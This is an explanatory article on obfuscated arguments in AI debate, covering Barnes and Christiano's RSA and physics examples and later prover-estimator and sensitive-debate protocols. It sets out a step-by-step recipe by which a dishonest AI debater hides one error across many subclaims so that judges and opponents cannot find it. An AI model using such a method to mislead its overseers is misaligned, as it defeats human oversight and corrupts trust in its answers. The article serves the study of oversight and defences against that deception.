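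4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would claim.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
6. Do the same for the new claims, many times over.

The 50% in step 2 hides the error. Suppose the answer is wrong. If the subclaim were obviously false, the opponent would attack it, and if it were obviously true, the opponent would attack the inference from the subclaim to the answer. When nobody knows whether the subclaim is true, the opponent doesn't know which of the two to attack. In the RSA argument, "no prime factor below X" is certainly true if the number is prime and uncertain if it isn't.

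After many repetitions, the debater may be defending a true claim, which is easy. Otherwise, they have collected many substantial false claims that they are allowed to assume, and with enough false assumptions it is easy to defend a false conclusion.

### The same construction in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, which lets readers check exactly where the error is. The notation P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q". In logic, this statement is false only when P is true and Q is false.

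Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and argues:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If A is true, then (2) is false, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If A is false, then (1) is false and (2) is true. So exactly one of them is false, and to find out which one, you have to find out whether A is true.

The debater now splits each claim again, using two more statements, B and C, that are each 50% likely to be true. To defend (1), the debater argues:

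- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend (2), the debater argues:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Suppose A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because each ends in A. The claim A ⇒ F is false, so the error must be in (2.1) or (2.2). If C is true, (2.1) is false because it leads from a truth to a falsehood, and (2.2) is true because its first part is false. If C is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false, by the same reasoning.

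Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are (2.1) and (2.2), which both end in it. If B is true, (1.1) is false and (1.2) is true. If B is false, (1.1) is true and (1.2) is false.

| Truth of the statements | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
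| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |

Each row has a 25% chance of being the actual one if A, B and C are independent. Exactly one of the four leaves is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

The second claim in each pair, (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, is logically equivalent to "if B is false, then A". The debater is therefore claiming that A holds if B is true and that A holds if B is false, which together imply A. When A is false, the false claim is the one whose condition is met. Dividing the possible factors of RSA-2048 into those below X and those above it splits the problem in the same way.

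The false leaf is therefore exactly as hard to find as the answers to the questions that the debater used for splitting. An opponent who knows whether A, B and C are true can find it immediately. But a debater cannot use just any uncertain fact. Nobody would be persuaded by an argument that a water level rises if a tossed coin landed heads and also rises if it landed tails. Steps 3 and 4 of the recipe, which require subclaims to have substance and sound natural, do not matter in the logical version, but they take most of the skill in a debate about physics. The logical version proves that a debater can spread one error thinly across many subclaims, but it does not show how often someone can find suitable subclaims on a real subject.

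### How thinly the error spreads

Each further level of splitting doubles the number of leaves, and still only one is false. Ten levels give 1,024 leaves (2¹⁰). A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 922 for a 90% chance. An honest debater who guesses which branch to follow at each of the ten splits has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf.

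In a recursive debate, the dishonest debater only has to write out the ten splits on the path the debate takes. An eleventh level would require one more pair of claims and double the number of places to look for the flaw.

The number of false leaves matters as much as the size of the tree. If 100 of the 1,024 leaves were false, 50 random checks would find at least one more than 99% of the time. This is why the definition requires that a few flaws be enough to invalidate the argument.

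Debaters who know a lot about the question can still run into this problem. Barnes and colleagues had already described a case in which debaters count how many numbers in an interval have some property. They can count short intervals exactly. For longer ones, they have a rule of thumb that is right on average but slightly off each time. They also know the exact total for one long interval.

The dishonest debater claims a total for this interval that is too high by *k*. To defend it, they estimate the count for each half with the rule of thumb, find how far the sum falls short of the claimed total, and add half of the shortfall to each estimate. On average, the figure for each half is now too high by *k*/2. The honest debater has only the same rule of thumb, so they can't tell which half contains the mistake and have to choose at random. Each further split cuts the error in half again. By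 the time the debate reaches an interval short enough to count, the dishonest debater's figure for it is probably right.

Barnes and colleagues estimate that such an argument contains about *k* errors, and that each random choice rules out catching half of them. If the total is too high by 8 and the debate has 20 levels, the honest debater reaches a wrong count about once in 130,000 debates.

### The physics trees

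Barnes and Christiano published three trees for false answers to physics questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node in a tree is a question with two answers, marked H for honest and D for dishonest. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node should together imply that the node's own dishonest answer is best. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to both of the first two subquestions should imply the answer "It speeds up". A tree is flawed if some node does not follow from the nodes below it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one beside it.

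Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every node. At the early splits, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake. A commenter noticed that, in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had assigned probabilities that spread their doubt evenly over the parts, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

For comparison, they drew parts of two honest trees. Each already had around 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. In the tree for a question about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf. One node was so poorly supported that the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had decided it. Repairing it would have meant restructuring that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

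At the leaves of an honest tree, the debaters barely disagreed, with the largest gap between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. But if an argument has 30 independent steps, each with a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore concede that each step is very likely true and still maintain that the whole argument probably fails.

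The judge must decide whether 100% or 96% is the better estimate for one step. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably an unreasonable demand. Their logarithmic scoring rule gives a similar threshold. If "about 100%" means 99.9%, the honest estimate earns the better expected score only when the judge is at least 98.9% sure that the claim is true. A layperson who has just learned what displacement means will rarely be that sure of a claim about icebergs.

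Free-text debates had similar cases. In one pair of debates, each side took turns defending an argument while the other questioned it. Barnes and Christiano were less certain that obfuscated arguments gave much extra help there to a dishonest debater, who could already be evasive or deliberately misread the opponent.

These trees are examples, and nobody measured how often debaters or judges failed to find the flaws in them. When the commenter asked whether other experts had tried, the answer was "Not systematically", with the caution that people may not be naturally good at this strategy even if AI systems could be. Barnes told Filan that the team had come up with a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them". The team believed that someone could become good at producing them with practice, but she did not think they had shown this in a way that should convince others. The trees are good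 evidence that obfuscated arguments can exist outside mathematics, but weak evidence about how easily a debater can produce one on demand.

### Length, jargon and rhetoric

An obfuscated argument can be clearly written. The dishonest case about RSA-2048 consists of two short sentences that anyone can understand, but even the debaters, who are the experts, don't know where the error is.

A long argument is not obfuscated if the honest debater knows where it goes wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate between a programmer who made a large change to a piece of software and a reviewer who claims that one function returns the wrong value. They trace the function to a single step that calls a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the software uses a different version from the one documented. The judge only has to check which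 version is in use. The code would be obfuscated if it failed in a way that neither debater could readily identify, whatever its length.

Length can also hurt an honest debater who has a complete rebuttal but too little room for it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* analyses questions where one side needs more complex arguments than the other. To prove the true answer, an honest debater may have to reveal a list of facts, while the opponent only has to avoid revealing any of them. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem, which forces the honest debater to use a turn pointing out an equally unlikely fix. The judge may run out of patience and go with a first impression. A longer debate or a more patient judge would help in these cases because the honest debater knows what to say, but more turns do little for an honest debater who doesn't know which of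 1,024 claims to attack.

Jargon, ambiguity, rhetoric and other forms of judge hacking work only if the judge makes a mistake. In the debate about the melting iceberg, for example, the honest debater knew that the trick relied on two meanings of "the iceberg" but had no short way to show it. Cross-examination was meant to provide one. An obfuscated argument, however, can win even if the judge decides every leaf correctly, because nearly every leaf the judge might see is true.

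The boundary is less clear when a debater has stopped thinking too early. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* described "weak obfuscated arguments", which come up whenever someone asks for the best of something. A debater gives the best answer found so far and may know that more work would turn up a better one. An opponent with a larger budget can usually expose this by doing the extra work and seeing whether the answer changes. A somewhat larger budget doesn't help with factoring RSA-2048, because there is no partial progress short of finding a factor.

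Another commenter suspected that gaps this wide might be rare. An obfuscated argument has to spread its error over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may often be difficult elsewhere, perhaps in ways that people could recognise. The commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about the correctness of a primality test, the honest side's subject in the RSA debate, to see what obstacles arise.

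## Why can't the honest debater, the judge or cross-examination expose it?

An honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument can only say that it contains a mistake somewhere. A judge can't rely on this, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument. Cross-examination doesn't help either, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the mistake is and so can't reveal it. Readers of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post suggested other ways to tell the two arguments apart, but most of them have the same problem.

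### The same exchange in both cases

Suppose an argument rests on 1,024 leaves. The opponent says the argument contains a mistake but can't point to it, and the debater replies that each step is almost certainly right. If the debater is honest, every leaf the judge checks holds. If the debater is dishonest and one leaf is false, the reply is still true, and a randomly chosen leaf holds 1,023 times out of 1,024.

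If a judge starts out undecided between these two situations, checking one correct leaf should raise the judge's confidence in the argument only from 50% to 50.02%. Fifty correct leaves should raise it to about 51%, and the judge would have to check about 910 to reach 90%.

The opponent's failure to find a mistake could be stronger evidence for the argument than one random check, depending on how good the opponent is at finding mistakes in arguments of this kind. If the opponent finds mistakes 95% of the time when they exist, an undecided judge should become about 95% confident in the argument when the opponent finds none. If the opponent's chance is 1 in 1,024, the failure is no better evidence than one random check. The judge has to ask the debaters how good the opponent is, but an honest debater and a dishonest one will both say that the opponent would have noticed a mistake.

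*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this shared ignorance formally. The debaters can consult both human judgement and the AI systems' learned shortcuts, which settle more questions than human judgement does but sometimes return "I don't know". In the worst case, a dishonest debater writes an argument in which the shortcuts return "I don't know" at every step, gives a definite answer each time anyway, and gets exactly one wrong. The opponent has the same shortcuts, so it has no reason to challenge one answer over another.

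Recursion is meant to let a debate settle an argument without writing it all out, but this works only if the opponent knows which step to challenge. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a human takes another 1,000. Writing everything out takes about a million steps, while a debate that examines just one of the original steps takes about 2,000. An opponent who doesn't know which step to choose must work through the whole million.

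### Why cross-examination finds nothing

In cross-examination, a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent. This forces a dishonest debater either to commit to every detail in advance or to give conflicting answers. A dishonest debater with an obfuscated argument can safely commit to every detail, because the honest debater still doesn't know where the flaw is.

In the RSA-2048 argument, for example, the honest debater asks saved copies whether "no prime factor below X" includes X itself, and they all give the same answer. The honest debater then asks about smaller and smaller ranges, and the copies always answer that the range contains no prime factor. These answers never contradict each other, and together they form an enormous table with at most two wrong entries, one for each prime factor. In the proof that cross-examination raises debate to NEXP, an honest debater with unlimited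 computation finds the wrong entry in such a table, but a debater with ordinary computing power would have to factor the number to find it.

The original design also let each debater see the other's internal computations. This would reveal a lie the opponent had planned, but not the location of a mistake the opponent never found. In that case, a copy that says it knows of no specific error in its argument is telling the truth.

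Recursion payments, the score that debaters give up to choose the next branch, fail for a related reason. They were supposed to favour the debater who knew where the mistake was, but in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows. If the argument has ten levels, an honest debater who chooses branches at random could give up score ten times for a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the mistake.

Cross-examination might still help in practice. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considered a model that has learned to translate by training on text in only one language, where the evidence for any translation is spread over a huge number of examples. The commenter suspected that even in this case a liar would find it hard to avoid contradictions for long. If so, enough questions might expose the lie without anyone having to find the original flaw. This was a hunch, and it would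 not apply to the factoring example, where the liar only has to keep answering "no".

### Arguing that the argument is suspicious

A commenter on the 2020 post summarized the finding as saying that an expert defending a false claim can usually find a flawed set of arguments that doesn't look suspect and that an equally good expert can't fault. The commenter suggested holding a debate about whether the dishonest side's argument is of this kind. The reply called this "the obvious next step" and added that the argument only has to look acceptable to the judge. An expert may well find it suspicious, but that doesn't help unless the expert can explain why.

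Often the expert's reason is experience. A physicist who has worked many problems might say that one way of setting up a question feels clean and another feels likely to get messy. Barnes told Filan that she might find a long argument about mechanics fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which ways of arguing were reasonable. A judge who knows little physics is in that position for every physics question.

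The dishonest debater can also claim the opposite experience, that working through the forces has given better results than reasoning from energy. The standard way to settle this in debate is for one debater to state how many times the method worked in each half of the examples they have seen, and for the opponent to challenge one of the counts. But Barnes pointed out that an efficient learner does not remember how well a rule did on each example. Without those records, neither debater would know which count to challenge.

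Barnes and Christiano hoped that a different method, known as "learning the prior" or *imitative generalisation*, might fill this gap. In Barnes's example, a model searches for a written guide to dog breeds that lets people who don't know the breeds label photographs correctly. People also rate how plausible each guide is. A guide that identifies huskies by the snow in the background might fit the photographs well but would be rated implausible. A debater could then appeal to the guide without reconstructing the evidence behind it. Barnes told Filan that she knew of no version that seemed likely to work. A guide to everything a model has learned would have to be readable by people and about as easy to optimise as a neural network.

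### Asking for the real reasoning, or for other experts

Another possible test is to check whether a debater's argument matches the reasons that led them to their answer. A dishonest debater's argument can't match, because they made it up to support an answer they don't believe. But an honest debater's argument may not match either. Barnes and Christiano note that experts use tricks and simplifications that rest on instinct. In a debate, experts have to justify each instinct to the judge or rebuild the argument without them, and either way the result can look nothing like their original thinking.

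Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describes a more extreme version of this problem. An AI system may act on statistical patterns in a large dataset, or on concepts that have no short description in ordinary language, and may be unable to put its reasons into words. Barnes was a little more hopeful in the interview with Filan, suggesting that people may be bad at reporting their reasoning only because they have rarely needed to keep track of it. Debate training rewards a model for explaining itself, so it might learn to reason in ways that are easier to explain.

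The researchers had not systematically shown the transcripts to other experts. Doing so would reveal how often a fresh expert finds the flaw in a human debate. It would be less useful as a remedy, because debate was designed for situations where the debaters know more than any available person, so there may be no better expert to consult. An expert who found the flaw could settle the debate by pointing to it, but one who only sensed that something was wrong would be in the same position as the honest debater, unable to show where the flaw is.

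Another reader doubted that most bad arguments work this way. The reader argued that people with different worldviews hold almost self-consistent sets of beliefs and justify each disputed belief with others, so comparing proofs step by step will never bring them to agree. Human debates do often fail for this reason, but obfuscated arguments are a different problem. The two AI debaters are copies of one model with the same knowledge, and both know that the obfuscated argument's conclusion is false.

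### Writing everything down, and the limit to MA

One suggestion from the 2020 discussion does work. Each debater writes out a detailed argument in advance, which the opponent can quote. If the honest debater quotes a statement and says it is unsupported, the dishonest debater has to point to the sentences that support it. This would expose the liar in the RSA case, because the proof of the primality test fits on paper, but nobody could write out a check of every possible factor below X. The honest debater could therefore quote the unsupported claim. The respondent agreed, and said debate would probably run much like this in practice.

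The drawback of making debaters write their arguments in full is that they can defend only what they have time to write. The earlier hope was that a short debate could establish the conclusion of an argument too large for anyone to write out, which in complexity terms meant reaching PSPACE. Under this requirement, debaters who run in polynomial time reach only MA, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Barnes and Christiano came to think that this limit applies to debate more generally, and that a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify.

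The researchers never expected debaters to have unlimited computation. They hoped a model would learn clever concepts that let it answer questions even when the human-readable argument for the answer is exponentially long, and that it could unpack whichever small part of the argument its opponent disputed. Obfuscated arguments undermine this hope because a model can know the answer through a clever concept without knowing which part of an opposing argument to dispute.

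Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if debaters would find its flaws by choosing branches at random. This can happen if the argument is small enough for a random search to hit a single flaw, or if it is *stable*, meaning that its conclusion can be false only if many of its steps are wrong. The size limit depends on how much computation goes into training. A million random debates would reach the one false leaf of a 20-level argument about once. For a 40-level argument, the chance that any of the million would reach it is about one in a million. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or stable enough.

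Human-readable arguments can be very long even when they exist. The extended Church–Turing thesis assumes that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that, if this is true, anything an AI system works out should have a version in steps that humans can judge, because human judgement is also a computation. That version should be only polynomially longer, but a polynomial increase can still be large. If the length is squared, a million steps become a trillion.

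Barnes and Christiano thought this limit had seriously hampered their experiments with people. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer, but they can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports the same confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. Experts have concepts that shorten their own arguments, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience. In the debate about water pipes, Barnes's perpetual motion argument did not help her find the mistake in the argument from Bernoulli's principle, because the two arguments used different concepts.

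The gap matters most when no honest argument is easier to search for mistakes than the dishonest one. It can also matter when the model has an honest argument that it understands well enough to spot any mistake, because it may have no way to convince the judge that it would have spotted one. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that she and her colleagues had fixed ambiguity and evasion by changing the rules, but that this problem would need "a completely different approach". No one had yet published the protocols designed to deal with it.

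### The same failure in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who consults copies of the model on subquestions. It has no opposing or dishonest debater, but like debate, it depends on breaking questions into smaller ones. Because the process repeats, each new model approximates a deeper tree of subquestions.

When a commenter asked how obfuscated arguments affect this method, the reply was that the equivalent problem is a breakdown containing questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Suppose a person asks one copy whether RSA-2048 has a prime factor below X and another whether it has one above X. Both copies are unsure and guess "no". The person concludes from these answers that the number has no prime factors, and the next model learns to give that answer. Another person might split the question into the steps of a primality test and get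 the right answer. An overseer who sees only the top of each tree of questions and answers can't always tell which breakdown is bad, and may have to examine the whole tree.

Barnes and Christiano called the problem a possible "important quantitative limitation" for both debate and amplification. The argument that it affects amplification is less developed, since it has no counterpart to the physics trees used for debate. A longer post on the subject was promised in the reply, but a later reader could not find it.

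### What rests on it now

By 2025, researchers were relying on debate in detailed plans for making AI systems safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and Buhl's sketch of one concerns an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre. In 12 hours, the agent might do one or two weeks of human work and return something like a research paper. Developers would train it through debate and continue the training while it is in use.

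To argue that success in debate makes the agent mostly correct, Buhl compares its answers with those of an imaginary process called M. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges decide every branch, which would take far too much computation. If the agent gives the same answers as M, or as a slightly altered version of M, and those answers are mostly true, then the agent's answers are too.

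Buhl calls obfuscated arguments the primary failure mode for the claim that the agent's answers match M's. M would reject an obfuscated argument because it checks every leaf, including the false one. Debaters with limited computation might never reach that leaf. Training would then reward the agent for an answer that M rejects, and training during use would continue to reward it. Buhl's sketch also puts each finished paper through several debates and accepts it only if it passes all of them, but this adds little protection if obfuscated arguments can win. If each debate had a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the flaw, 100 independent debates would have only about a 9% chance of catching it.

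One of the sketch's key assumptions is therefore that there are no obfuscated arguments. The others are that human judgements are reliable enough and that the agent does not hold back from exploring winning strategies during training. Buhl relies on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to meet the first assumption. The plan also has to deal with truths that a model knows only from many examples. Buhl thinks these may be especially common in AI research, where people often can't justify step by step why they think an experiment is worth running. Buhl did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

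Google DeepMind's plan describes cross-examination as a remedy for a debater who asserts something on one branch and denies it on another. It lists obfuscated arguments among the remaining problems and calls the search for rules that avoid them an active area of research. It also acknowledges that debate can't achieve its purpose if an honest debater has no efficient way to counter arguments made in bad faith. DeepMind's researchers still intended to put most of their work on this kind of supervision into debate, partly because they could study its theory before superhuman systems exist.

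## Can different debate rules defeat obfuscated arguments?

Since 2023, theorists have published three protocols under which a dishonest debater can't expect to win with an obfuscated argument. All three also restrict honest debaters. Doubly-efficient debate (2023) makes them write out every step of their argument. Prover-estimator debate (2025) and a protocol from October 2026 let them skip most steps, but only if the argument is stable enough that small errors in its subclaims wouldn't overturn its conclusion. In each protocol, one debater, Alice, defends an answer and the other, Bob, disputes it. Either may be dishonest.

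### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate for debaters that, like real AI systems, can run only for polynomial time. In their model, human judgement is an *oracle*, a black box that returns a yes-or-no verdict on any question. The debaters know enough about people to predict these verdicts, so they can consult the oracle freely, and only the judge's questions take up a person's time.

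Alice writes out her full reasoning, including every verdict she predicts. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person at most once. If the reasoning takes *T* steps, the honest debater does on the order of *T* log *T* work and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Debate uses two debaters because human judgement is a black box, with no precise mathematical description. Complexity theorists have proved that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true statement in PSPACE, but their method needs such a description of the computation. The theorem fails when the computation consults a black box. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible in that case.

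An obfuscated argument fails under these rules because Alice has to finish it, as she would under the 2020 suggestion that debaters write their arguments in full. If her argument is short enough to write down, Bob can check each step until he finds the error.

People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol has Alice predict probabilities. In one example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning that leaves out any with clear flaws. Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

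Small errors in many such predictions can add up, so this version also depends on how sensitive the final answer is to them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*. If the probability of every verdict shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* times that amount. The judge needs a number of verdicts proportional to *K*², however long the transcript is. With the constants printed in the paper, that is about 20 million verdicts even when *K* is 1, although a version they checked by computer uses different constants.

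The bigger limitation is the same as in 2020. Honest debaters can defend only what they have time to write. A programmer defending a large software change would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursion would remove the need to write all this out, but it would also make obfuscated arguments possible again.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an attempt to keep recursion by testing whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. In the factoring example, Bob secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain factors of the product. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes, so he can catch Alice if she falsely claims that she can answer such questions.

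This works for factoring because it is easy to make a factoring problem with a known answer. It is hard to make a typical problem together with its solution in some other cases, such as proof-of-work puzzles, where a solver searches for an input that a scrambling function turns into a required pattern. A commenter added that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". Someone replied that this would count against Alice only if the two problems were similarly difficult, and that nobody knew how to express that similarity usefully. They also mentioned a different protocol, "coming soon", with better properties.

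### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to choose which subclaim to challenge, and he lost if he couldn't find the false one. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to say how likely each subclaim is. Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*. A debate works as follows:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
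2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules compare the probability that these figures imply for the whole claim with the one Bob gave before. Alice gains if they differ in the direction she named and loses if they differ in the other direction.
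5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.

After a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides the last subclaim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer often can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the code is obfuscated, the reviewer can give low probabilities, and the programmer can't reliably show that any of them is unreasonable.

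Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into two halves. Exactly one half is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of 0%. He then gives each half 50% and says that they are never both true. Together, these imply 0% for the whole claim, so Alice gains nothing. If Bob could only give a separate probability for each half, he could not rule out both being true, and Alice would gain from the mismatch with his original 0%.

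Alice must now choose a half and say whether its 50% probability is too high or too low. She doesn't know, so on average she again gains nothing. After ten such splits, Bob gives the remaining subclaim a probability of 1,023/1,024. If Alice says this is too low, she gains 1/1,024 in the 1,023 cases out of 1,024 where the subclaim is true, and loses 1,023/1,024 in the one case where it is false. Her average gain is zero, and the debaters' ignorance, though unchanged, now hurts her.

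Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result. For any fixed strategy that Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. To construct it, they start with Bob treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever some test built from Alice's own abilities can tell his probabilities from the true answers, they adjust the probabilities in the direction the test indicates. This kind of step-by-step correction is called *online gradient descent*, and a standard result limits how many adjustments it needs.

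Nobody can run this procedure, because it requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good Bob exists and doesn't need much more computation than Alice, but training still has to find him. The bound on his computation also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, *q*. It contains a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat *q* as a small constant.

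In the proof, Alice has to commit to a strategy before Bob chooses his response. The result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader chooses the best strategy given how a follower will respond. To imitate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

The debaters also need the same knowledge. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the protocol needs some guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows. Using similar models and letting Bob see Alice's thoughts could provide that guarantee. A much stronger Alice could steer the debate through arguments that Bob can't defend against.

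### Why the rewards grow, and why honest arguments must be stable

To be useful, a protocol must reward honest debaters as well as give liars nothing. An honest Alice could lose out if Bob gives her true claim a low probability and then gradually returns to the truth, so that none of his later probabilities looks badly wrong. To prevent this, the protocol multiplies the stakes each round by a factor ρ (rho), which also measures how stable Alice's argument has to be.

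With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, the opening reward is worth 1/4,096. Alice receives it if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability. The consistency checks that follow have stakes of 1/1,024, 1/256, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, in order, and the judge's final verdict has a stake of 1.

Suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0%. This saves him 1/4,096 in the opening round. If he tells the truth in the next round, his figures contradict his first answer, and he loses 1/1,024, four times what he saved. He can try to delay the loss by hiding his lie in smaller errors about the subclaims. But if the argument is stable, his largest error can shrink by at most a factor of four each round, while the stakes grow by the same factor, so delaying doesn't help.

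Lying does help Bob if the argument is unstable. Suppose Alice's claim holds only if all 100 steps are right. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and says that exactly one step is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. His figures are consistent, and he is off by only one percentage point on each step. Alice picks a step. If Bob tells the truth in the next round, he loses 0.01 × 1/256, or about 0.00004, but the original lie saved him about 0.00024, so he beats Alice even though she is honest.

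Under the corrected definition, an argument is ρ-stable if flipping each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε flips the conclusion with probability at most ρε, however the flips are correlated. In the 100-step argument, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is at least 100.

The original preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others, and this caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the July 2026 version, found and repaired the mistake. Under the repaired theorem, an honest Alice with a stable argument earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels. An Alice who is always wrong earns at most a small amount, which Bob can reduce by doing more computation.

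Only the honest side needs a stable argument. A dishonest Alice with an unstable argument still earns about zero, but in the worst case so does an honest Alice. Later criticism focused on the honest case.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the June post announcing the protocol. But she did not think the work should be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She also found the paper's title, which describes the protocol as avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the title in the 2026 version but describe their result there as mitigating the problem.

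Jacob Pfau, another researcher working on debate, asked her to explain. He suggested that she might already have thought obfuscated arguments threatened only completeness, the guarantee that an honest debater can win. If so, he said, the work should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. She answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, and that she had always seen them as a completeness problem. She said the post was about how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones, and she had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

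The RSA-2048 example supports her. The dishonest list of intervals and the honest proof of the primality test are each correct only if every step is correct. The rules protect the judge from the false list because an honest Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about each part, but a dishonest Bob can defeat the honest proof in the same way.

Brown-Cohen and Irving accept most of this. Irving replied "I agree with this!" to her first comment. Their announcement had already credited her 2020 post with raising the need for stability, and had said they couldn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They write in their paper that the protocol has to reject unstable arguments because it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones.

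The disagreement is therefore about how useful a guarantee of soundness is by itself. The guarantee does improve training. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, and she does better with it than with fragile ones, so training should push her to look for it. This is better than relying on a judge to guess which long arguments to trust. But the guarantee is of little use in fields where true answers have only fragile arguments, such as mathematical proofs, which a single wrong step can invalidate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use the new protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

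Barnes wanted a protocol that could recognise when debaters understand an argument well enough to know which branch would contain a flaw. In the primality proof, mathematical concepts let them check a proposed lemma quickly, but they have nothing similar for the list of intervals. A protocol that detected this difference could accept long, fragile arguments like the primality proof. She added that it still wouldn't cover things a model knows but can't support with any argument that people understand. She also hoped that obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, which no theorem about protocols can settle.

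### Measuring how fragile an argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Everyone has agreed in advance on a rule, the *aggregator*, for working out from these answers whether the whole claim is true. For example, the claim might be true if most of its subclaims are.

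Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in Alice's answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, with odds set by the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the bottom, the judge decides a single leaf, and Alice wins if her answer matches the verdict.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some modelling assumption, and counts 66 that do. A majority is 50, so if most papers don't support the assumption, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding one she is wrong about. Sixteen random picks would all miss less than 1% of the time. For large collections where Alice counts exactly two thirds in favour, Li and colleagues put the chance for a single pick at one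 in four.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, she loses the majority if she is wrong about even one of them. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Li and colleagues think it reasonable to make Alice lose in this case. They argue that people should distrust an argument that depends on uncertain human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong.

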